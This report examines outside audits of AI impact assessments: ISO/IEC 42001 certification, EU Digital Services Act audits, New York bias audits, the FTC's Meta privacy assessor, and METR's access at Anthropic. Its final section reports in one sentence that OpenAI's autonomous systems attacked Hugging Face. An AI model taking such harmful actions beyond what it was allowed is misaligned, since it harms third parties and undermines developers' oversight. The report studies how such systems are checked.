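Neither large dataset gives a figure for outside audits of impact assessments. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO report how many companies assess their AI and how many list an outside audit among their bias controls, but it would be a mistake to combine these two figures. The World Benchmarking Alliance looks for the assessment and its results, which come before any outside audit of the assessment.

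An audit could easily take place without any public record. A large customer might insist on one before signing a contract, or an insurer before issuing a policy, and both would normally agree to keep the findings confidential. The counts therefore can't show that such audits never happen.

Almost no technology company publishes the results of its assessments, so a company that had paid for a thorough audit might announce it in one sentence, such as "an independent firm reviewed our AI impact assessment process". The same sentence could describe an expert who spent a month testing a hiring tool's claims about age, or one who spent an afternoon checking that every form was signed. Publication would help readers tell these audits apart only if it covered which assessment the auditor examined, what criteria they used, what evidence they saw and what they found wrong.

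Public bodies have come closer to this than companies have. Britain's data protection regulator announced its verdict on the content of Snap's assessment, but only after the launch. Canadian federal departments must publish at least a summary of each peer review before launch.

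## What certification auditors examine

A company that says an independent firm has reviewed its AI impact assessment process may mean that it holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. Private firms called certification bodies audit companies against it and issue the certificates.

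Auditors will probably read some of a company's impact assessments, but the general rules for certification audits do not specify how many. They mainly check whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. They may notice errors in an assessment, but they do not have to verify that every assessment is correct.

### What the standard requires

An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. A certified organisation must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. It must also consider the 38 controls, or specific measures, in Annex A, but may leave one out if it justifies this in a document called the statement of applicability.

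The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. Two clauses and four controls deal directly with impact assessments:

| Part of the standard | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Clause 6.1.4 | Define a process for assessing how its AI could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse, and use the results in its risk assessment |
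| Clause 8.4 | Carry out assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes, and keep all the results |
| Control A.5.2 | Establish the assessment process |
| Control A.5.3 | Document the results and keep them for a defined period |
| Control A.5.4 | Assess the effects on individuals and groups throughout the system's life |
| Control A.5.5 | Assess the effects on society throughout the system's life |

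*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the assessment as required only for systems with a high potential impact. The two clauses have no such limit, although ISO's separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42005, lets companies reserve full assessments for high-risk systems. Neither clause expressly requires the first assessment before release, but the auditor can hold a company to that deadline if the company sets it in its own procedure.

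Designated managers must also approve the residual risk, and Microsoft's 2022 form had no field for this. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a manager could accept a hiring tool that shortlists older applicants at a third the rate of younger ones.

### From the scope to the certificate

The company first chooses the scope, meaning the activities, products and teams the certificate will cover. The scope can be very narrow. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a single platform for checking and reporting sales data, used only by certain sales and marketing managers. The certification body must make sure the scope includes all the significant processes and risks of the AI system in question, but a company could still certify its chatbot and leave out its hiring tool.

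The audit follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces these rules. The practical details below come from certification bodies, which sell audits and so have an interest in presenting them as thorough.

In stage 1, the auditor spends one or two days reviewing documents that cover the scope, the policies and the company's method for assessing impacts, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025). Tamura works for Schellman, a US certification body. The auditor points out possible problems, and the company typically has 4 to 12 weeks to fix them before stage 2.

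Stage 2 takes from three days to nine or more. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work and samples their records to see whether the procedures operate in practice. If the company has failed to meet a requirement, she records a nonconformity. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* defines a major nonconformity as a missing or failed part of the management system, or something that raises serious doubt about whether the system can achieve its aims. A minor one is a weakness that has not yet done significant damage.

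The certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before issuing a certificate. It can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. The auditor must not recommend a solution, presumably because she would later have to judge her own advice.

Someone who did not carry out the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the first audit, according to Tamura. Before the certificate expires, they audit the whole management system again.

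The certification body can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. A rejected job applicant could therefore complain to the body that certified the hiring tool's developer, if she knew that body existed.

### How many assessments the auditor reads

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but lets the certification body decide the sample size. Neither Tamura nor LRQA gives a typical figure. The company must keep the results of all its impact assessments, and stage 2 covers how it manages impacts, so an auditor could hardly avoid looking at some assessments, though she has little time for each.

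If a lone auditor divided nine eight-hour days equally among the 38 controls, the four controls on impact assessment would get less than eight hours in total. In a three-day audit, they would get about two and a half hours. She would also need time for the main clauses. She could read a few assessments carefully or skim dozens, but she could not check the claims in 40 of them.

If an auditor picks five of a company's 40 impact assessments at random and only one of the 40 is poor, she has a one in eight chance of picking it. If ten are poor, she has a 78% chance of picking at least one. A certification audit is therefore much better at finding a company that often writes poor assessments than at finding one poor assessment in an otherwise careful company.

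ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, calls for auditors to select evidence based on risk, so a hiring tool should be more likely to be examined than a spam filter. LRQA still warns clients that sampling can miss problems, and every audit report must carry a disclaimer about sampling.

The auditor mainly compares the assessment file with the standard and the company's own procedure. Under NABCB's checklist, she must check in stage 2 whether the company follows its own rules. She must also determine whether the management system is effective, which gives her some room to judge the content. LRQA requires companies to show that their assessment of AI risks is relevant and appropriate to their operations. On that basis, an auditor could reject an assessment of the hiring tool if it never mentioned applicants.

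The auditor could also question the assessment's conclusions indirectly. The company must design its risk assessment process so that repeated assessments can produce consistent, valid and comparable results. If two teams rated the same harm very differently, the auditor could ask why. But the general audit rules do not require the auditor to repeat a bias test, interview applicants or decide independently whether the tool is fair.

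### A poor assessment at a certified company

The hiring tool's developer could pass its audit and receive a certificate even if the tool's assessment had a problem. Whether the auditor noticed the problem would depend on what it was and how much she examined.

| Situation (invented) | Would the auditor find the problem? |
|---|---|
| The certificate covers only the developer's chatbot | No, because the hiring tool is outside the scope |
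| The tool is in scope, but she samples other files | No |
| She opens the file, and the section on misuse is blank | Yes |
| The team claims to have run an age test that it never ran | Only if she asks for the results |
| The team ran the test on 12 applicants over 50 | Only if she checks the number and knows that it is too small |
| The team reports a large age gap, and an authorised manager accepts it | The assessment is accurate, so she may have nothing to correct |

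The invented age test would be fairly easy to expose. Another control in Annex A requires the company to document how it tests its systems, so the auditor could ask for the test records and find none. But if she had three hours for all the impact assessments, she might see a completed field and move on.

In the last case, the age gap might be illegal even though the company had followed its procedure. The auditor must consider whether the management system enables the company to meet its legal obligations. But under the general rules, "a management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit."

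Even if the auditor found the blank section, she might treat it as a minor nonconformity, and the developer could then be certified without delay by promising to complete it. An employer would see the same certificate whether or not she had found it.

### Who checks the auditors

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to add AI-specific requirements to the general rules. According to NABCB, each auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year of AI-related work. The audit team as a whole must understand impact assessment, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system.

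Someone on the team should therefore realise that 12 applicants are too few for an age test. But one year of AI-related work could be spent writing policies, and an auditor with that experience might not know how to judge a statistical test.

To limit conflicts of interest, the standard also bars a certification body from advising its clients on managing AI or carrying out their internal audits. The client must declare in advance any information it will not show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do their job without it, the audit cannot go ahead. These protections are useful, although the companies that a certification body audits still pay its fees.

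Accreditation checks the certification body itself. The accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and its staff's competence, and watches it carry out an audit. It repeats the process every year, according to Schellman's *ISO 42001* (2025). In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for accreditation. UKAS, Britain's accreditation service, accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

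A firm can also issue certificates without accreditation. Schellman describes an organisation that claimed, before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 had come out, to be the first to be certified. Schellman, which is accredited, has a commercial reason to stress the difference, but the difference still matters to buyers because with an unaccredited certificate there may be no outside check on the auditor's competence.

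Accreditation makes the certificate more trustworthy but does not extend what it covers, because the accreditation body examines how the certification body works and does not retest the hiring tool. Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, a British accountancy body, similarly warns in its *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that ISO/IEC 42006 applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001, though people sometimes assume it applies to every kind of AI audit.

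### Which AI companies hold certificates

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its ISO 42001 certificate in November 2024. It covers four services: Bedrock, a platform for building on AI models; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that the audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. The original certificate came eight months before ISO published its requirements for certification auditors.

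Mastermind, a certification body, issued Microsoft a certificate for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as certified services. The certificates may not cover every Microsoft product with "Copilot" in its name.

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, names Google Cloud, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified too, but does not give the certification dates or the products covered. Buyers would need the scope on each certificate to know whether it covers the product they want. The number of certified organisations worldwide is uncertain. Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, claimed in October 2026 that fewer than 400 held the certificate, but gave no source.

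#### What outsiders can read

A certificate states its scope, its dates and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. That statement is a separate document, so a buyer with only the certificate cannot see which controls the company left out. The certification body must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but keeps most other information confidential. LRQA, for example, does not normally share its reports without the client's permission.

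Outsiders can usually read the certificate but not the audit report. Microsoft is an exception and offers both for Microsoft 365 Copilot through its Service Trust Portal. A full report must describe the auditor's findings and refer to the evidence, so customers could learn from it about nonconformities that the certificate leaves out. They might still not learn which impact assessments the auditor had read.

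### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

A small employer that wants the hiring tool cannot send its own auditors to the developer. But it can learn from a certificate covering the tool that an outsider has found a working procedure for impact assessments and will return to check it. The yearly visits also give the developer a reason to keep its records in order. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing AI risks.

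Companies may also need certification even when no law requires them to assess their AI. According to Schellman, Microsoft requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to get certified. This probably leads to more impact assessments, but it is less clear whether it leads to better ones, because the certification bodies describe the benefits without comparing the assessments of certified and uncertified companies.

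The main danger is that buyers mistake the certificate for a judgment of the product. Aventra, which sells AI software for managing workers, claimed in a press release that its certificate let customers "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months (LiveNews.co.nz, *Among the Giants*, 2026). An employer that skipped its review would be relying on a check of Aventra's procedures instead of checking how the software treats its own staff.

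Larger companies can blur the distinction too. Microsoft wrote that its certificate shows Foundry Models and Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party", which a reader could easily take to mean that someone had tested them. Microsoft is more careful on its overview page, where it describes the validation as covering how it manages AI risks and tells customers who want their own certificate to hire an assessor.

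To prevent this confusion, the certification rules forbid companies from implying that the certification body has certified a product, and require the certificate to state that it does not authorise product labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise explains that a certificate attests that a process has been documented and audited, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

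*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not show that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, European standards bodies published a separate standard for the quality controls that the Act requires of developers. Once the European Commission recognises that standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, which is not the case for companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001.

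*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises ISO/IEC 42001 for checking whether management processes exist but not what staff understand. This is slightly unfair, because the standard requires companies to ensure their staff are competent and to keep evidence of it. But an engineer can have the right degree and training record without knowing why their company's hiring tool ranks older applicants lower.

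One remedy is to report on the process and the system separately. For AI that controls physical machines, *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes leaving the auditor's original finding unchanged and adding a separate diagnosis of the system's security. An employer buying the hiring tool could similarly ask whether the certificate covers the tool and whether the auditor read the tool's impact assessment, and then ask the developer for the age-test results.

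## Outside audits that the law requires, and what they found

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can skip it. Three legal schemes make outside review mandatory. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to pay for a yearly audit that covers their own risk assessments. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools. An order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, requires Meta to submit its privacy programme to an outside assessor.

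### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, including Facebook, X, TikTok, Booking.com and AliExpress. In August 2026 the European Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The rules start to apply four months after the Commission designates a service, so ChatGPT's first risk assessment is due around the end of the year.

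Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the text of the Act, requires each platform to assess the "systemic risks" arising from its design, operation and use. These are risks to society at large, such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections, and harm to privacy or children's rights. The platform must do this at least once a year and before deploying any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, which makes the document an impact assessment as well as a yearly report. The Act does not define a critical impact, so the platform makes the first judgment about which features qualify. Article 35 requires the platform to take measures to reduce the risks.

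Under Article 37, an independent auditor must check every year whether the platform has met these and dozens of other duties. Each platform pays for its own audit, as Google (2025) notes in its response to one. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the conditions of independence. The fee cannot depend on the result, and nobody may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also may not do other consultancy work for the platform for a year after the audit.

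The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds the practical rules. The platform must give the auditor access to documents, staff, algorithms and test environments. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with high but not absolute confidence. A platform that gets "positive with comments" has still complied. If the auditor makes recommendations, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't.

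These auditors have far better access than a certification auditor who samples a few files, and their task is harder. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) says the Commission's rules require auditors to analyse whether the platform "diligently identified, analyzed, and assessed" its risks, and whether its safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment has no such audit of its content.

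### The published audits

The first audits came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found mostly favourable opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X was the only service with a negative opinion on these duties. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors gave no opinion on the main risk duties.

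Audits of 23 services followed in late 2025. Temu and XNXX should also have published theirs, but had not done so by December, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG counted these opinions on the risk duties:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, including before major new features | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
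| Consider how algorithms, moderation and advertising affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Take measures to reduce them | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

There are so few services that 5% is a single platform. A much higher share of auditors' opinions, 87%, was positive on the duty to keep the supporting documents, where it is easy to confirm that a file exists.

The overall opinions look far worse. Nineteen of the 23 services got a negative one, because failing a few of the dozens of duties is usually enough. The most common failure in 2025 was not telling people promptly what had happened to the content they reported, which is unrelated to risk assessment. The number of negative opinions is therefore a misleading guide to what auditors thought of the risk assessments.

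KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, sees "steady improvement" because the share of negative opinions across all duties fell from 11% to 6%. But the calculation seems to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and the two years' figures cover different sets of platforms. X also changed auditors between the two years, and its negative opinions disappeared.

The 2026 reports were still arriving at the start of December. In one early case, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The case shows that an auditor can disagree with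 a client on substance, although Pornhub did not change its position after the first year's finding.

### What the auditors declined to judge

In the first audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. In both cases, these included the core duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission was investigating the platforms under these provisions, and EY reasoned that the Commission might have important evidence that the auditors had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised its members to withhold conclusions in such cases.

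Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act. The platforms had not obstructed anyone, and EY wrote that Facebook "cooperated fully". Albert suspects that the firms were worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The worry is understandable, and an auditor who lacks evidence should say so instead of guessing, but it is always possible that someone else knows more than the auditor. These investigations can last for years, so the platforms under the most suspicion may go longest without an opinion on the duties in question.

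Where auditors did reach a conclusion, they mostly examined the process. In its report on YouTube, EY describes inspecting the scoring criteria, thresholds and reasoning behind each risk. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned the criteria or judged the risks itself. An auditor who took this approach to the fictional hiring tool would check that the team had scored every harm for likelihood and severity, but not whether "low" was the right score for the age gap.

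The auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY largely copied its audit criteria from the Act, adding Meta's definitions where they existed. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient.

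The Commission is partly to blame for this, because its rules require auditors to base their criteria on information about the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel reads that only as permission to use the same measurements, since an auditor who adopts the platform's reading of the law is no longer checking compliance with it. His reading makes better sense of the Act, but a cautious accountant could easily read the rules the other way.

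The auditors examined algorithms less than the Act seems to intend. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems. EY did compare YouTube's recommendation code and documentation with what the company had told the public. The comparison shows that YouTube described its algorithm correctly, but not how the algorithm affects users, such as a 14-year-old who watches for three hours a day.

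Auditors treated the duty to assess new features before launch in the same way. At least three of the first audits, those of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal rules on when a feature needs its own assessment. Albert points out that the auditors could instead have named a feature that should have had one. A year later, KPMG found that auditors were still asking for better documentation of how platforms assess new products.

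Advocacy groups have criticised the assessments themselves. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied those from 2023 to 2025, found five major gaps and doubted that the documents could provide meaningful accountability (EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026)). Arning, writing for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, reports no meaningful progress between two sets of reports in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. These groups want stricter enforcement, so they have reason to be hard on the platforms. Even so, if most of the auditors had tested the quality of the assessments, the audit reports would probably contain more of the same complaints.

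#### X changes its auditor

FTI, a consultancy outside the Big Four, audited X in the first year, including the matters the Commission was investigating. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data risks, but never produced it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had listed this policy only as a safeguard, when it could also add to the risks because the posts stay online.

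An audit of an assessment should find faults like these, and finding them took no special technology. X declined to follow the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

X then hired BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the two years. X was free to do so, and EU rules for some other audits require companies to rotate auditors so that the relationship does not become too comfortable. But if a platform can replace a critical auditor with a quieter one, every other auditor has a reason to be careful about criticizing its client. The Act would be stronger if the Commission had to approve the choice of auditor, as the FTC does for Meta.

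### TikTok Lite and Grok

In two cases, a platform appears to have launched a feature without assessing it. In April 2024 TikTok introduced TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that this would be addictive, especially for children. It gave TikTok 24 hours to supply the risk assessment that the company should have written before the launch.

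TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards throughout the EU. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another to get around the promise. The Commission made these commitments legally binding and closed the case without ruling on whether TikTok had broken the law. The commitments still apply, and TikTok could be fined for breaking them.

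This is the clearest success of the duty to assess before launch, and no auditor was involved. A regulator asked for a document, didn't get it, and had the power to stop the feature within weeks. KPMG gave no conclusion on the article that contains the duty in its audit of TikTok, which came out at the end of the year.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had the platform's Grok chatbot undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 sexual images of children, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, and whether it had done so before deploying them.

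X had written three yearly risk assessments by then, and according to Vergnolle none of them covered Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. Article 34 explicitly covers related systems, so the argument that Grok is a separate product, which might be X's best defence, looks weak. X had also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", although it described the area as "highly adversarial" in one of its reports.

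The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. X's 2026 assessment acknowledges that AI can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it mostly treats such images as made elsewhere. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that was for breaking transparency rules. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

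An auditor could have caught the problem first. BDO's audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, according to X (2025), a period that ended before the scandal but when Grok was already available on X. An auditor with a list of everything X had launched could have asked for the assessment of each major feature and found that Grok's was missing. The same check would have exposed Microsoft's unapproved Bing trial in India.

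### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit but not an impact assessment. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city has needed an independent bias audit less than a year old. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. A vendor may still commission an audit and share it with its customers.

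The main result is an impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 150 of 300 men (50%) and 60 of 200 women (30%). The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, so the ratio for women is:

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

The tool selects women at 0.6 times the rate it selects men. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though a rejected woman could use the figure in a lawsuit under another law.

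The ratios must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Hispanic women. They don't have to cover age. The fictional hiring tool shortlisted older applicants at a third of the rate of younger ones, an age ratio of 0.33, but its developer could publish a complete and accurate audit every year without mentioning that ratio.

The audits have another weakness when a tool gives each applicant a score. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women do, the ratio is 1, even if men have 28 of the 30 highest scores. An employer that interviewed only the top 30 of 800 applicants would then get a perfect audit result while interviewing at most two women.

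#### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers have not necessarily broken the law. Some may use no automated tool, or none for jobs in the city. Others may use one that the law does not cover. The rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer can reasonably decide that it needs no audit if its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, but it can also decide this, with much less justification, if they never look past the 30 highest-scoring candidates. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because neither employer posts an audit. Wright and colleagues call this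 "null compliance".

The city could find out more, since it can ask employers what they use. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, not of any hiring tool. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

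The department had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company may account for several of these, and some employers might have had a valid explanation. Even if half of the instances turned out not to be violations, the department would have missed most of the problems in a small sample it had already examined.

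The Comptroller also found that the department had particular trouble when an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department took in complaints inconsistently and kept incomplete records of them. It also reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them.

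The fines start at $500 for a first violation and rise to $1,500 for later ones, though each day can count as a separate violation. An employer with a poor impact ratio may prefer a small chance of a fine to publishing evidence that a claimant could use. The law therefore gives employers the strongest incentive to publish when their tools do well and they have little to lose.

### Meta's outside privacy assessor

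Facebook (now Meta) already had an outside privacy assessor during its best-known privacy scandal. Under an earlier FTC order, the accounting firm PwC reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

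After that scandal, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020 and lasts 20 years. The company must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before releasing it, and write down the risks and safeguards when they are significant. The review is in effect an impact assessment limited to privacy. Meta has since automated part of it.

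The FTC must approve the assessor, who reports on whether the whole privacy programme works, including the product reviews. The assessor does an initial six-month assessment and then one every two years. To avoid a repeat of PwC's clean report, the order requires the assessor to gather evidence, take samples and run tests, and not to rely mainly on what managers say. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) adds that the report must identify "any gaps or weaknesses".

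Facebook hired Protiviti, a consulting firm, whose first 230-page report covered the six months to April 2021. Protiviti described the design of Facebook's privacy programme as logical and comprehensive, but wrote that gaps in it showed that "substantial additional work is required", as quoted in MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. This result was more useful than PwC's, and it came from an assessor that Facebook paid but the government had approved.

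The public knows much less about what Protiviti checked. Several paragraphs listing the documents it reviewed are blacked out in the released version, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Meta told MLex that the FTC chose the redactions, with input from Meta and Protiviti, to protect commercial information. Readers therefore can't tell how many product reviews Protiviti read, or whether it compared any of them with the finished product.

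In May 2023 the FTC cited the report in proposing to tighten the order. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the agency wanted to stop Meta from making money from children's data and to restrict its use of facial recognition. The FTC also proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps. That would have made release depend on an outside assessor's opinion, which none of the three schemes now does.

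Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) called the proposal "a political stunt" and pointed out that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement. The objection about timing is reasonable, since a new programme is bound to have gaps. In an April 2024 response to the FTC, Meta (2024) said that it had addressed all of the assessor's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment supported the programme's design and growth. Much of the supporting text in the public copy is blacked out, so outsiders cannot verify these claims from it.

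The FTC does not appear to have adopted the changes it proposed in 2023, and the 2020 order remains in place. In October 2025 the Center for Digital Democracy (2025) cited the order's review and assessment duties in a letter urging the FTC to act on Meta's plan to use people's conversations with its AI for advertising.

### How the three schemes compare

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 | FTC order on Meta |
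|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the Act, including risk assessments. In practice, mostly the process | The system's selection or scoring rates | The privacy process, including product reviews |
| Who chooses and pays | The platform | The employer or vendor | Meta, with the FTC's approval of the assessor |
| What the public sees | The risk assessment, the audit report and the platform's reply, with redactions | A summary with the impact ratios | No publication required. The FTC released a redacted first report |
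| What follows a bad result | The platform adopts the recommendations or explains why not. The Commission may investigate and fine it | Nothing under this law | Meta has to fix the gaps. The FTC may go to court or seek a stricter order |

The DSA gives the public the most to read. A researcher can compare X's risk assessment with FTI's criticism of it and judge which is more convincing, which nobody can do with the assessments of a private company outside the scheme. But X's second audit period began in August 2024 and the report came out in November 2025, so a user worried about a feature launched at the start of that period would have waited 15 months to learn what the auditor thought.

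New York's summaries are the easiest to understand and compare because every auditor has to calculate the same ratio. This is possible because the law covers a narrow question. A platform's effect on elections can't be expressed as a single ratio, which helps explain why DSA auditors resorted to checking documents. They could still have used more numbers than they did. For example, FTI ran standard tests of X's readability and stated the benchmark. An auditor could also send a platform 500 reports of illegal posts and count how many it handled correctly.

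Requiring the FTC to approve the assessor is the best protection against a company choosing a friendly one, but this approach makes the least information public. A legislature could require both a regulator's approval of the auditor and a published report listing the assessments the auditor read. The law would also need to cover assessments that the company never wrote. TikTok Lite and Grok came to the European Commission's attention because people could see the features, but an employer can rank applicants for years without anyone outside knowing that there is something to audit.

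## Outside assessors at the largest AI developers, and the dispute over compulsory audits

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their offices. These assessors can see far more than a certification auditor or a New York bias auditor can, and one group has published its review of a company's own risk assessment. But they mainly study whether AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than questions such as whether a hiring tool is fair to people over 50.

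Anthropic and OpenAI were both under pressure at the time. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the details alarmed people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same.

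### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, the company shows the information to METR, which publishes its conclusions.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic gives six employees of METR, an outside assessor, company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or confidential legal advice. They don't normally see the architecture of Anthropic's models either, because they also work with its competitors and might leak it by accident. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague.

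METR doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish, but Anthropic can make it remove information in agreed categories, such as trade secrets, and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may still tell readers how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators are on lower tiers with less access, and those on the lowest can publish only what the company approves.

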